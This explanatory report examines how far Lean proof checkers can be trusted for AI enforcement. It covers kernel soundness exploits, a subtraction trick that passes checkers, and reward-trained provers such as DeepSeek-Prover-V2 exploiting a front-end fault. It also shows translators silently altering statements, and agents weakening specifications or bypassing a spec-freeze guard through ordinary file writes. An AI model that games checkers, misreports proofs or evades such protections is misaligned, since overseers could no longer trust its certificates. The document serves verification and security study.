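In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the failure to two unrelated faults. The official kernel did not check the types of certain arguments in nested data definitions. Nanoda did check them, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited both faults by placing an expression that the old nanoda would accept where the official kernel did not check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because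 its author had copied that part of the design.

Kumar had a commercial interest in the episode. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two programmers who work on formal proof, the disproof was part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a rival checker he co-wrote. The two checkers failed to catch the cheating, but according to the post, anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could spot it.

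Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) records that at least one also affected people who used comparator without a second kernel.

Selsam reported three further routes to a proof of a falsehood, which Lean's developers closed on 21 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) gives the details:

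- The kernel's verdict on whether two expressions were equal could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this fault, and nanoda rejected both.
- The kernel sometimes failed to reject an expression whose type did not make sense. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well. The developers believe that lean4lean would not have.
- A counter in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that manages memory while a program runs, could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Kernels that do not use this runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

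### A kernel with its own proof

Lean's developers responded by making it easier to check a proof more than once. A command introduced in October exports a proof and uses a bare version of the official kernel to recheck it inside a sandbox. A stricter setting adds four more kernels and a version of the official one that stops when its memory becomes corrupted instead of risking a wrong answer. A public testing site, the Lean Kernel Arena, now has 36 checkers.

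More checkers make it harder to slip a false proof past all of them, but each may still have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes an attempt to remove that uncertainty. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, began in late July with a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on set theory. Each accepted proof would come with its own justification, so nobody would have to trust the checker in general. The prototype handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

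Breitner's next checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets for which all the accepted statements are true. A contradiction is not true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept one. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof does not slow con-leche down. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

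### What a verified kernel still takes on trust

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, offers some reassurance by citing work from 1997 that showed how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory, extended with axioms that certain very large sets exist. An error in that theory would call much of mathematics into question, and an operator could hardly count on one. Consistency is enough for the cluster gate's rule, but Kang and Kim point out that other kinds of theorem depend on the soundness of Lean's logic, which is a stronger property.

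The argument is also circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If that kernel had a fault, the proof could in principle be wrong. This risk is limited because the proof would have to trigger the fault, by accident or by somebody's design, and an outsider can check the same proof with nanoda.

The compiler and the runtime are a more practical concern. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and treat the answer as true. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Marc Ilunga of the security firm Trail of Bits describes a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition on an extreme input. This contradiction let Ilunga "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. Running compiled code this way adds an extra axiom, which appears when a reader asks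 Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on, and a careful outsider would reject any certificate that relies on such an axiom.

Con-leche is itself a compiled Lean program, so a compiler fault could make it unreliable too. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler as well, so an outsider who runs both checkers gains protection against a fault in either compiler. Both checkers still run on chips, and a rival state may not trust the manufacturer.

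### Whether a second checker helps

Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned whether independent checkers are useful at all in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Checking a proof separately also means storing it in full, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't start either.

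Paulson prefers a smaller kernel. In systems such as HOL Light, the kernel contains a few simple rules, and people derive complicated data definitions from them. A mistake in such a derivation cannot create a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's kernel has those definitions built in, and the Collatz fault was in that part. Paulson recommends HOL Light, or Candle, a version of it with a correctness proof.

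De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same case. The false proof passed only because two programs had separate faults, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected it. A stored proof also lets the kernel run in its own process, apart from the code that produced the proof. De Moura considers this essential because an attacker can write files directly or tamper with memory, so the kernel must be able to reject a bad proof without help from any other part of Lean.

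The August results weaken Paulson's claim because nanoda rejected both of the false proofs that the official kernel had accepted through the comparison fault. But people built these exploits on purpose, so there is still no example of a second checker catching an error during ordinary use. Both kernels accepted the other false proof, which shows that two teams can make the same mistake.

Stored proofs have an advantage for outsiders that Paulson's argument leaves out. In the HOL tradition, a proof is usually a script that builds the theorem inside the running system, so repeating the check means running the author's program. An exported Lean proof contains no program to run, which matters because a rival state would much rather read a large file from the operator than run the operator's program.

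How much a second checker adds also depends on whether the error is accidental or deliberate. If each of two checkers lets through one honest mistake in a hundred, and their faults are unrelated, together they let through one in ten thousand. This calculation fails when somebody constructs the proof to deceive, because that person can search for a file that fits both sets of faults, as Kumar's did. An operator can try a false certificate on every public checker before releasing it, but not on a checker it has never seen. A rival state that can write its own checker therefore has good reason to keep it private. If that checker rejected the certificate, the state could point to the step that failed, and others could examine it.

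Years ago, in an exchange archived by the Isabelle project, Paulson said he knew of no work spoilt by a soundness bug, but of many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models and incorrect axioms. That experience comes from people who wanted their own proofs to be right, whereas an operator who wants outsiders to accept a false certificate would look for a rare soundness bug to exploit.

### Whether AI systems cheat unasked

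An honest operator might also publish a false certificate if the AI that wrote it exploited a fault in the checker because that was easier than finding a real proof. Breitner regards this as theoretical so far. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, though he had seen publicity stunts that made it look as if one had.

Faults outside the kernel can also let bad proofs through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examined DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by trial and error to write Lean proofs. At least three of the model's claimed solutions to benchmark problems depended on a fault in Lean's front end, which translates what users write into the kernel's language. An audit in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) looked for the same pattern and rejected four apparent solutions at one search budget and eight at another.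 The fault has since gone, and a check of the axioms exposes such proofs, so the cases are compatible with Breitner's remark about kernels. They do show that a model can come to use a fault without being told to look for one, because training rewarded any proof the software accepted.

Breitner's observation should give an outsider little reassurance, because it concerns what AI agents do when nobody asks them to cheat, and a dishonest operator can ask them to. OpenAI's models found several faults within weeks of starting to examine the kernel, and OpenAI reported them. An operator with an equally capable private model could keep the faults it found secret.

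### The cost of checking a very large proof

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at it. Buzzard recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

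That arrangement is fine among mathematicians, but a suspicious outsider could not accept it. If the operator supplies the computer, it can also control what the computer displays, so the outsider would still have to trust the operator.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a larger test. On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of 17 million lines. It had 175,187 modules, and the exported file was about 62 gigabytes. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof came with a four-page note and no paper, so anyone who wanted to confirm it had only the Lean code to check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks.

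| Checker | Result on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| nanoda | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | Declined, because they did not yet support one kind of definition in the proof |

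Declining a proof is different from rejecting it, but an outsider with only the standard release would have had no verdict from either verified kernel. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the fastest independent check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. A company can rent a machine with that much memory, and a state has thousands of them, but few private citizens own one.

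The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. Several checkers had accepted it, including the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and others written in various languages. Two tools had also confirmed that the theorem proved was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. (Whether a formal statement means what people think it means is a separate problem.)

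A certificate for the cluster gate would be tiny by comparison. The invariant argument takes a few lines, and even a full version covering the machine code would probably fit on a laptop. The computing resources needed for checking would matter for plans such as Dalrymple's, in which a certificate must cover a policy acting on a scientific model of the world. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest developments. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. The operator of an ambitious enforcement system could publish everything and still leave most outsiders unable to check it.

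### Proof as a social process

In 1979, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a well-known attack on program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, use the result in their own work and find the mistakes. Proofs about programs are long and dull, they said, so nobody would check them this way, and there would be little reason to believe them.

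They were right that nobody would read such proofs. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their confidence without anyone reading the 17 million lines. There was still a social process, but it mostly concerned the checkers and the statement. Chen found a fault in nanoda, Hulin and Selsam found faults in the official kernel, Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to its core, and Breitner built a checker with a proof. This work benefits every proof checked in Lean, including those too dull for anyone to read.

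Public checking depends on people taking an interest. Dozens of volunteers checked the Riemann proof within a day. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and Buzzard found in mid-November that for many of these nobody had yet done the necessary tests. The first certificate for an enforcement system would attract plenty of attention, but the fortieth routine update might attract none, so a dishonest operator would do better to wait until then before cheating.

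Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a different objection to relying on checkers. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists until the argument compels belief. Lean mechanises the sceptic, he says, but someone who only hears that Lean accepted a proof has not been through the dialogue and does not know for themselves that the theorem is true.

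This describes a member of the public well. Someone who reads in a newspaper that the gate's certificate passed has to trust the newspaper, the people who ran the checker and the people who wrote it. A rival state could download the certificate, run nanoda and con-leche on its own machines, and perhaps add a checker of its own. It would still rely on other people's work, since hardly anyone there will have studied con-leche's proof, but it would not rely on the operator, and it could replace any authority it doubted. Friedman reasonably wants mathematicians to understand why a theorem is true, but an outsider to AI enforcement can do without that understanding of the gate's proof, provided it has read the rule and the model.

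Even with several checkers, it is unclear how long a deliberate deception could last. In their post on Lean soundness bugs, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether an AI-written Lean proof will fool people within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, attract at least two experienced Lean programmers, and go at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. Max expects this to happen because training rewards models for getting past the checker and models are improving quickly. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts would notice in time, because an exported proof cannot run code while they examine it and they can inspect it in many ways.

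A false certificate also remains on record. Anyone can recheck it whenever somebody improves a checker, so an operator that relied on a secret fault in a checker could be exposed years later by its own published file. This risk should deter an operator that expects to answer to others for a long time, but it would matter less to one that needed the deception to last only for a single training run.

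## Studies of whether formal statements say what was meant

A sound checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a reader may have a different statement in mind. Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example on his blog, Xena. In ordinary notation, his Lean code defines Fermat's Last Theorem as follows:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

Lean compiles this statement, but it is false. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0.

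A mistake that makes a statement unprovable will probably come to light when someone tries to prove it and fails. A mistake that weakens a statement is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval (or any other non-empty compact set) reaches a maximum. In the correct version, there is a point *x* such that for every point *y*, the function is at least as large at *x* as at *y*. If a translator swaps "there is a point *x*" and "for every point *y*", the statement becomes that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*. This is trivially true, since *x* can be *y* itself. Lean accepts both statements, and both have valid proofs.

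### A false reading of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2026), Karazoupis tested whether a deliberately misleading version of it could pass Lean's checks.

The trick relies on Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which never gives a result below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. For each even number *n* from 6 upwards, Karazoupis asked for odd primes *p* and *q* such that (*p* + *q*) − *n* is zero, instead of asking that *p* + *q* equal *n*. The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean the subtraction condition requires only that *p* + *q* be no larger than *n*, so 3 and 3 work for every *n*. The proof used the standard definition of a prime and no extra axioms, and it passed all six kernel checks in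 the online version of comparator.

Simple addition exposed the trick, because at *n* = 20 the proof uses 3 and 3, which add up to 6, not 20. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers with ordinary integers and found the pair wrong for every one except 6. The experiment doesn't show whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The kernels worked correctly, because the strange statement they checked is true.

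The same trick would work on a gate. Suppose an operator wrote the limit as "the remaining allowance, *L* − *u(j)*, is never below zero", where *u(j)* is the number of operations job *j* has used. If *L* is 100 and a job has used 5,000 operations, ordinary arithmetic gives −4,900, so the job has broken the rule. Lean's natural-number subtraction gives 0, so no job can break the rule. An outsider who expected ordinary subtraction would see nothing wrong.

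### How often statements and claims differ

OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers gives some idea of how often formal statements differ from a paper's claims without any intent to deceive. Buzzard reported in November that about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that in around 38 of these cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had claimed only that the code went with the papers, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the code proved its main theorem.

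Even when the right theorem is present, its meaning may depend on definitions that nobody has read. The company Axiom published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Many of these lines describe the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those descriptions carefully.

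Buzzard considers the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. The theorem rules out any group that is not on the list, so if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would probably be false. This is good evidence for mathematicians, who can assume that Axiom was trying to prove the real theorem. It does not help outsiders to AI enforcement, because an operator who wrote too lenient a rule would find compliance easier to prove.

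*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can reduce how much reviewers have to read. It starts from a theorem and collects every definition in the project that affects the theorem's meaning, leaving out the proofs. In one OpenAI project, only 24 of 4,550 declarations affected the meaning of the main theorem. Shen and colleagues showed that the theorem in the project's paper guarantees a two-dimensional geometric object with certain properties, whereas the Lean version does not specify the dimension. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes, but an AI reviewer with access to the whole project reported that the paper and code agreed. Shen and colleagues have not yet measured whether reviewers do better with the tool.

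The same group (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) then tested six language models as reviewers in *LeanReviewBench*. They gave each model 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, along with the relevant definitions and the original mathematical claims. The statement did not match the claim in 110 cases, but this does not show how common mismatches usually are, because the group had searched the projects' histories for mistakes. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the statements correctly, so it made about 34 errors. That figure is uncertain because another OpenAI model supplied the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases that model was unsure about.

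### Translators that repair what they translate

An operator might ask an AI system to turn an agreed text into a formal rule, but such systems often change a sentence's meaning to get something Lean will accept. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a program that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, so the matrices could not be multiplied. The program kept revising its translation until it compiled, and so corrected the student's mistake.

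*FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with 12,784 reasoning steps and versions of them altered to contain errors. All four specialised translators tested often corrected errors silently. General-purpose models did this much less often.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss one of these cases in *The proof is in the spec*. The step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" is wrong because the right answer is 45. It became provable when a translator declared *x* to be a natural number, because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Similarly, a gate's rule would restrict no jobs if it applied only to jobs that met an impossible condition.

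### A theorem about faithful translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the weaknesses of current models don't fully explain the problem. Their first example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and as Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the code requires five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

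Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code cannot show that the paper's intermediate steps are correct, though they accept that it establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper contains an error. Outsiders seldom need those steps, but they may well rely on an operator's plain-language summary of its rule, and a proof about the formal rule does not show that the summary is accurate either.

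Bastounis and colleagues then prove a general limit, using an imaginary textbook. The textbook's author picks *p*ₑ, the polynomial numbered *e* in a list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author defines *n*ₑ as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation *p*ₑ(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, then sets *r*ₑ = 1/(*n*ₑ + 1) and remarks that (*r*ₑ + 1)² = *r*ₑ² + 2*r*ₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *n*ₑ exists. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to translate the passage if *n*ₑ exists and to decline if it does not.

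If the list contains every such polynomial and *k* is at least 9, no program can decide for every *e* whether *n*ₑ exists, because polynomials with nine unknowns can encode computer programs. For each program, the list contains a polynomial whose equation has a solution for *n* exactly when the program halts on input *n*. For that polynomial, *n*ₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even a device that could solve the halting problem could not decide this for all programs. Bastounis and colleagues also construct more complicated passages whose difficulty increases without limit.

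Trying translations until Lean accepts one does not solve the problem. For example, the equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 always has a solution, with *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so *n*ₑ does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets *n*ₑ to 0 and *r*ₑ to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

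The theorem applies to a single procedure that must handle every passage and always give an answer, not to a translator that may answer "I don't know". Like Rice's theorem, it leaves individual cases open. People drafting one rule can prove that everything it mentions exists, or reword it so that the question does not arise. The cluster rule refers to counters, a limit and a signature check, which always have values. The theorem does rule out a system that can turn any plain-language instruction into a faithful formal rule without ever making a mistake or asking for help.

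AI systems have not done well at checking one another's translations either. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in spring 2026 Meta announced an AI translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked at one book for which Meta reported success with 56% of the target statements, and could not find a statement without a fatal error.

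### One training run in ten jobs

A rule can also miss its purpose even though every word in it is clear. Suppose negotiators agree that nobody may train a model with more than *L* operations without a licence, and an engineer writes this down as "no unlicensed job exceeds *L*". A developer without a licence can then train a model with 10 × *L* operations by splitting the training into ten jobs of *L* operations each, where each job after the first continues from the file the previous one saved.

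Petrie and colleagues would carry the total over from one job to the next, and a rule that does this has to count a job's ancestors. Let *A(j)* be the set that contains job *j* and every earlier job whose output *j* uses, directly or indirectly. The new rule is that the jobs in *A(j)* may use at most *L* operations in total unless *j* has a valid licence. The developer's second job now begins with a total of *L*, so the gate refuses its first batch. (Whether the gate can find out which outputs a job uses is a question about the world model.)

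The repair decides a case that the negotiators may never have discussed. If a company takes a model trained under licence with 50 × *L* operations and adapts it to legal documents with another 0.01 × *L*, the total is 50.01 × *L*, so this small job needs a licence. If the rule left licensed ancestors out of the sum, the company would not need one. Both versions are precise, and a proof checker would accept either.

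### Tests with known answers

The easiest way to audit a specification is to try it on cases where people already know the right answer. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) distinguishes true equivalence of meaning from validation tests that a computer can run, which only approximate it. Such tests can still catch serious mistakes before anyone writes a program or a proof.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a way to test whether a program's specification says what was meant. The tester collects sample inputs with their correct outputs and checks that the specification accepts them all, then changes each output to a wrong one and counts how many the specification rejects. A low count means the specification is too permissive.

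In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the automated test showed that an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. The same evaluation found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

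For the cluster gate, the list of cases would include some that the rule must forbid, such as the ten-job run, which the engineer's first version fails. But the test catches this error only if somebody thinks of splitting a run. Outsiders should therefore add their own cases, since a rival state has every reason to look for tricks that the operator would rather leave off the list.

### Specifications that the prover cannot edit

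An AI agent that cannot prove a statement may weaken the statement instead. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tries to prevent this in a project where AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of verified checkers. A person first reads each specification and judges whether it expresses what they want. Separate AI agents look for counterexamples, and each one they find becomes a permanent test. The specification is then frozen, and software blocks the agents implementing it from changing it, though they can report that it is unworkable.

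Philipp attacked this protection with three planned edits to frozen specifications, and two succeeded. The software had blocked the agents' editing tools but not ordinary commands that write to a file. After a repair, all three edits failed. Philipp warns that this shows only that these three attacks no longer work, and that an agent could still get around the protection because the protection runs under the agents' own user account.

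One formal description of a programming language failed four of six independent reviews before Philipp froze it, although the automatic validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer produced a false result that the system validated and certified. Philipp also found faults in a published standard, including a definition with a misplaced bracket. However, nearly all the reviewers were copies of the same AI model, so they may miss the same errors.

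A specification can still be wrong after it is frozen to prevent changes. One of Philipp's frozen specifications requires that a checker accept a proof only if the claim is true. A checker could satisfy this while secretly rejecting some valid proofs or copying its input to a spy. Philipp concludes that only human review of the specification can catch such backdoors. The cluster rule has the same gap, because a gate that refused all of a rival's licensed jobs would not break it.

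Outsiders can also keep their own fixed copy of the rule. According to Reservoir, Lean's package registry, users of comparator keep the trusted statement in one file and the submitted proof in another, and list the axioms the proof may use. Each rival state can therefore test the operator's proof against its own copy. For Lean's public leaderboard, people review each new problem statement before it enters the benchmark, and comparator then checks the solutions. The review has to come first because comparator takes the trusted statement as given, which is why it accepted Karazoupis's proof.

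### Short statements that the full theorem implies

A full specification may be too long for most outsiders to read. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) has AI agents write the full specification *S* and prove that the program satisfies it. The agents then write a shorter statement *S′* in simpler terms and prove that *S* implies *S′*. A reader who studies only *S′* and understands its terms may underestimate what the agents proved but cannot overestimate it.

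The evidence comes from a single case. Over five weeks, Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed a small group of AI agents that built a compiler, an operating program and a chip design. He read none of the proofs. The restatements for these systems total 1,884 lines of Lean, compared with about 20,000 for the verified software and chip tools. Hickey did not test whether other people could understand the restatements, and he does not claim that the method would work as well for anyone else.

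Outsiders would gain more if they wrote *S′* themselves. A rival state could write "no chain of unlicensed jobs uses more than *L* operations" and ask the operator to prove that the published rule implies it. An operator with the per-job rule could not prove this, because the ten-job run is a counterexample, and the attempt would reveal the gap. The state would still have to read the operator's definitions of words like "job", since a misleading definition would affect the short statement as much as the long one.

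### Asking people what they meant

All these methods depend on somebody who knows what the rule is for. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". He uses "intent formalization" to mean turning what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. He argues that software should prompt the user about the cases most likely to cause misunderstanding.

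A system called TiCoder does this for small programs. It generates several candidate programs from the same request, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering no makes clear that the result should not contain repeats, and TiCoder discards the programs that include them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

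Those were short, self-contained functions. Lahiri's list of unsolved problems includes software that handles many events at once or whose state changes over time, and a gate on a busy cluster is such software. His method also assumes that a single user's intention determines what the specification should say, while an enforcement rule comes from several parties.

The method could still help them draft a rule. Engineers could write several formal versions of the licence rule, have software search for jobs on which the versions differ, and ask each party whether those jobs should be allowed before anyone signs. The search would soon find the case of the company that adapts a licensed model, because the version that counts all ancestors forbids its job and the per-job version allows it. If the parties all give the same answer, the engineers can discard the versions that contradict it. Different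 answers would mean that the parties disagree about what the rule should be, which a more careful translation cannot settle.

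## Faults found in formally verified software

Engineers have used verified software long enough, and attackers have tested enough of it, to give some idea of where a program can still fail even when its proof is sound and the statement proved is well chosen.

### A microkernel and a helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification describes. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found 144 more.

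Klein and colleagues stated that they assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine. Four years later, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the need to assume the compiler was correct for one type of processor by proving that the machine code matched the C. The assumption about hardware turned out to be false on some machines. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in most Intel processors that let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. The Intel version of seL4 was vulnerable, and its developers had to add a workaround.

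DARPA, the US military's research agency, had attackers test seL4 in HACMS, its programme to develop secure software for vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, describes the work. At the start, a red team easily took over an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then used verified components to rebuild the software of several vehicles, including Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. In one test, the red team had six weeks to attack Little Bird and began with full control of a section of its computer that ran Linux and the camera. The team could crash that section but could not get out of it or disturb the flight.

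The Little Bird engineers had not verified Linux, which surely had flaws, so they relied on verified software to contain it. A cluster could similarly use a small verified gate beside a large, unproved program that schedules the jobs. But Little Bird's owners wanted the containment to hold, whereas outsiders must also worry about a cluster operator who wants to bypass it.

Verified cryptography is in much wider use. Cryspen, a company that sells verified software, says in its post *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that Firefox and Linux both include code from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library. Those projects also reviewed and tested the code thoroughly, so the proofs are not the only reason it works well.

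### Searches for faults

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) compared ordinary C compilers with CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Their tool wrote random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and checked whether the results differed. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, produced wrong code at some point.

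CompCert's wrong results came from its front end, which reads the source code and was unverified at the time. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified optimising stages, even after about six years of processor time, although the other compilers all had bugs in those stages. They did find a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert had produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold anything below −32,768. The model left out this limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such numbers. It did, so the mistake caused an error message instead of a faulty program.

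Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017) examined three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. These systems keep data consistent across several machines, even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the proved protocols.

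Some of the bugs were serious. In a system called Verdi, the shim turned clients' requests into text without properly handling special characters, so a client could insert an extra command into a request. The proved code then carried out that command correctly. A cluster gate that reads licences and job descriptions from strangers would need similar code, and a mistake there could result in the proved part receiving something different from what was submitted.

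### A proof that left out an event

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, begins with a handshake in which a device and a router agree on a secret key. Researchers proved the handshake secure in 2005. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) nevertheless showed how to break WPA2's protection.

When the device receives the third of the handshake's four messages, it installs the key and sets a packet counter to zero. The encryption is safe only if the device never reuses a counter value with the same key. An attacker within radio range can block the device's reply, which makes the router send the third message again. The device then reinstalls the key and resets the counter, so it encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used. This can let the attacker read them.

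The theorem was still true, because the attacker never learned the key. The theorem's model covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not when the device installs it.

The cluster gate could have the same weakness. Its proof includes a step in which the gate starts job *j* and sets *u(j)*, the count of operations used, to 0. Suppose the limit *L* is 100, an unlicensed job has used 96 operations, and its owner resends the message that started it. If the gate treats this message as a new start, it resets *u(j)* to 0 and lets the job use another 96 operations, for a total of 192. The invariant holds the whole time because *u(j)* never exceeds 100, but *u(j)* no longer matches the number of operations the chips have performed.

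### The runtime beneath lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and unpacks files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems covers any data *d* smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, a formally verified program, in spring 2026. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. In about 19 hours and 105.8 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

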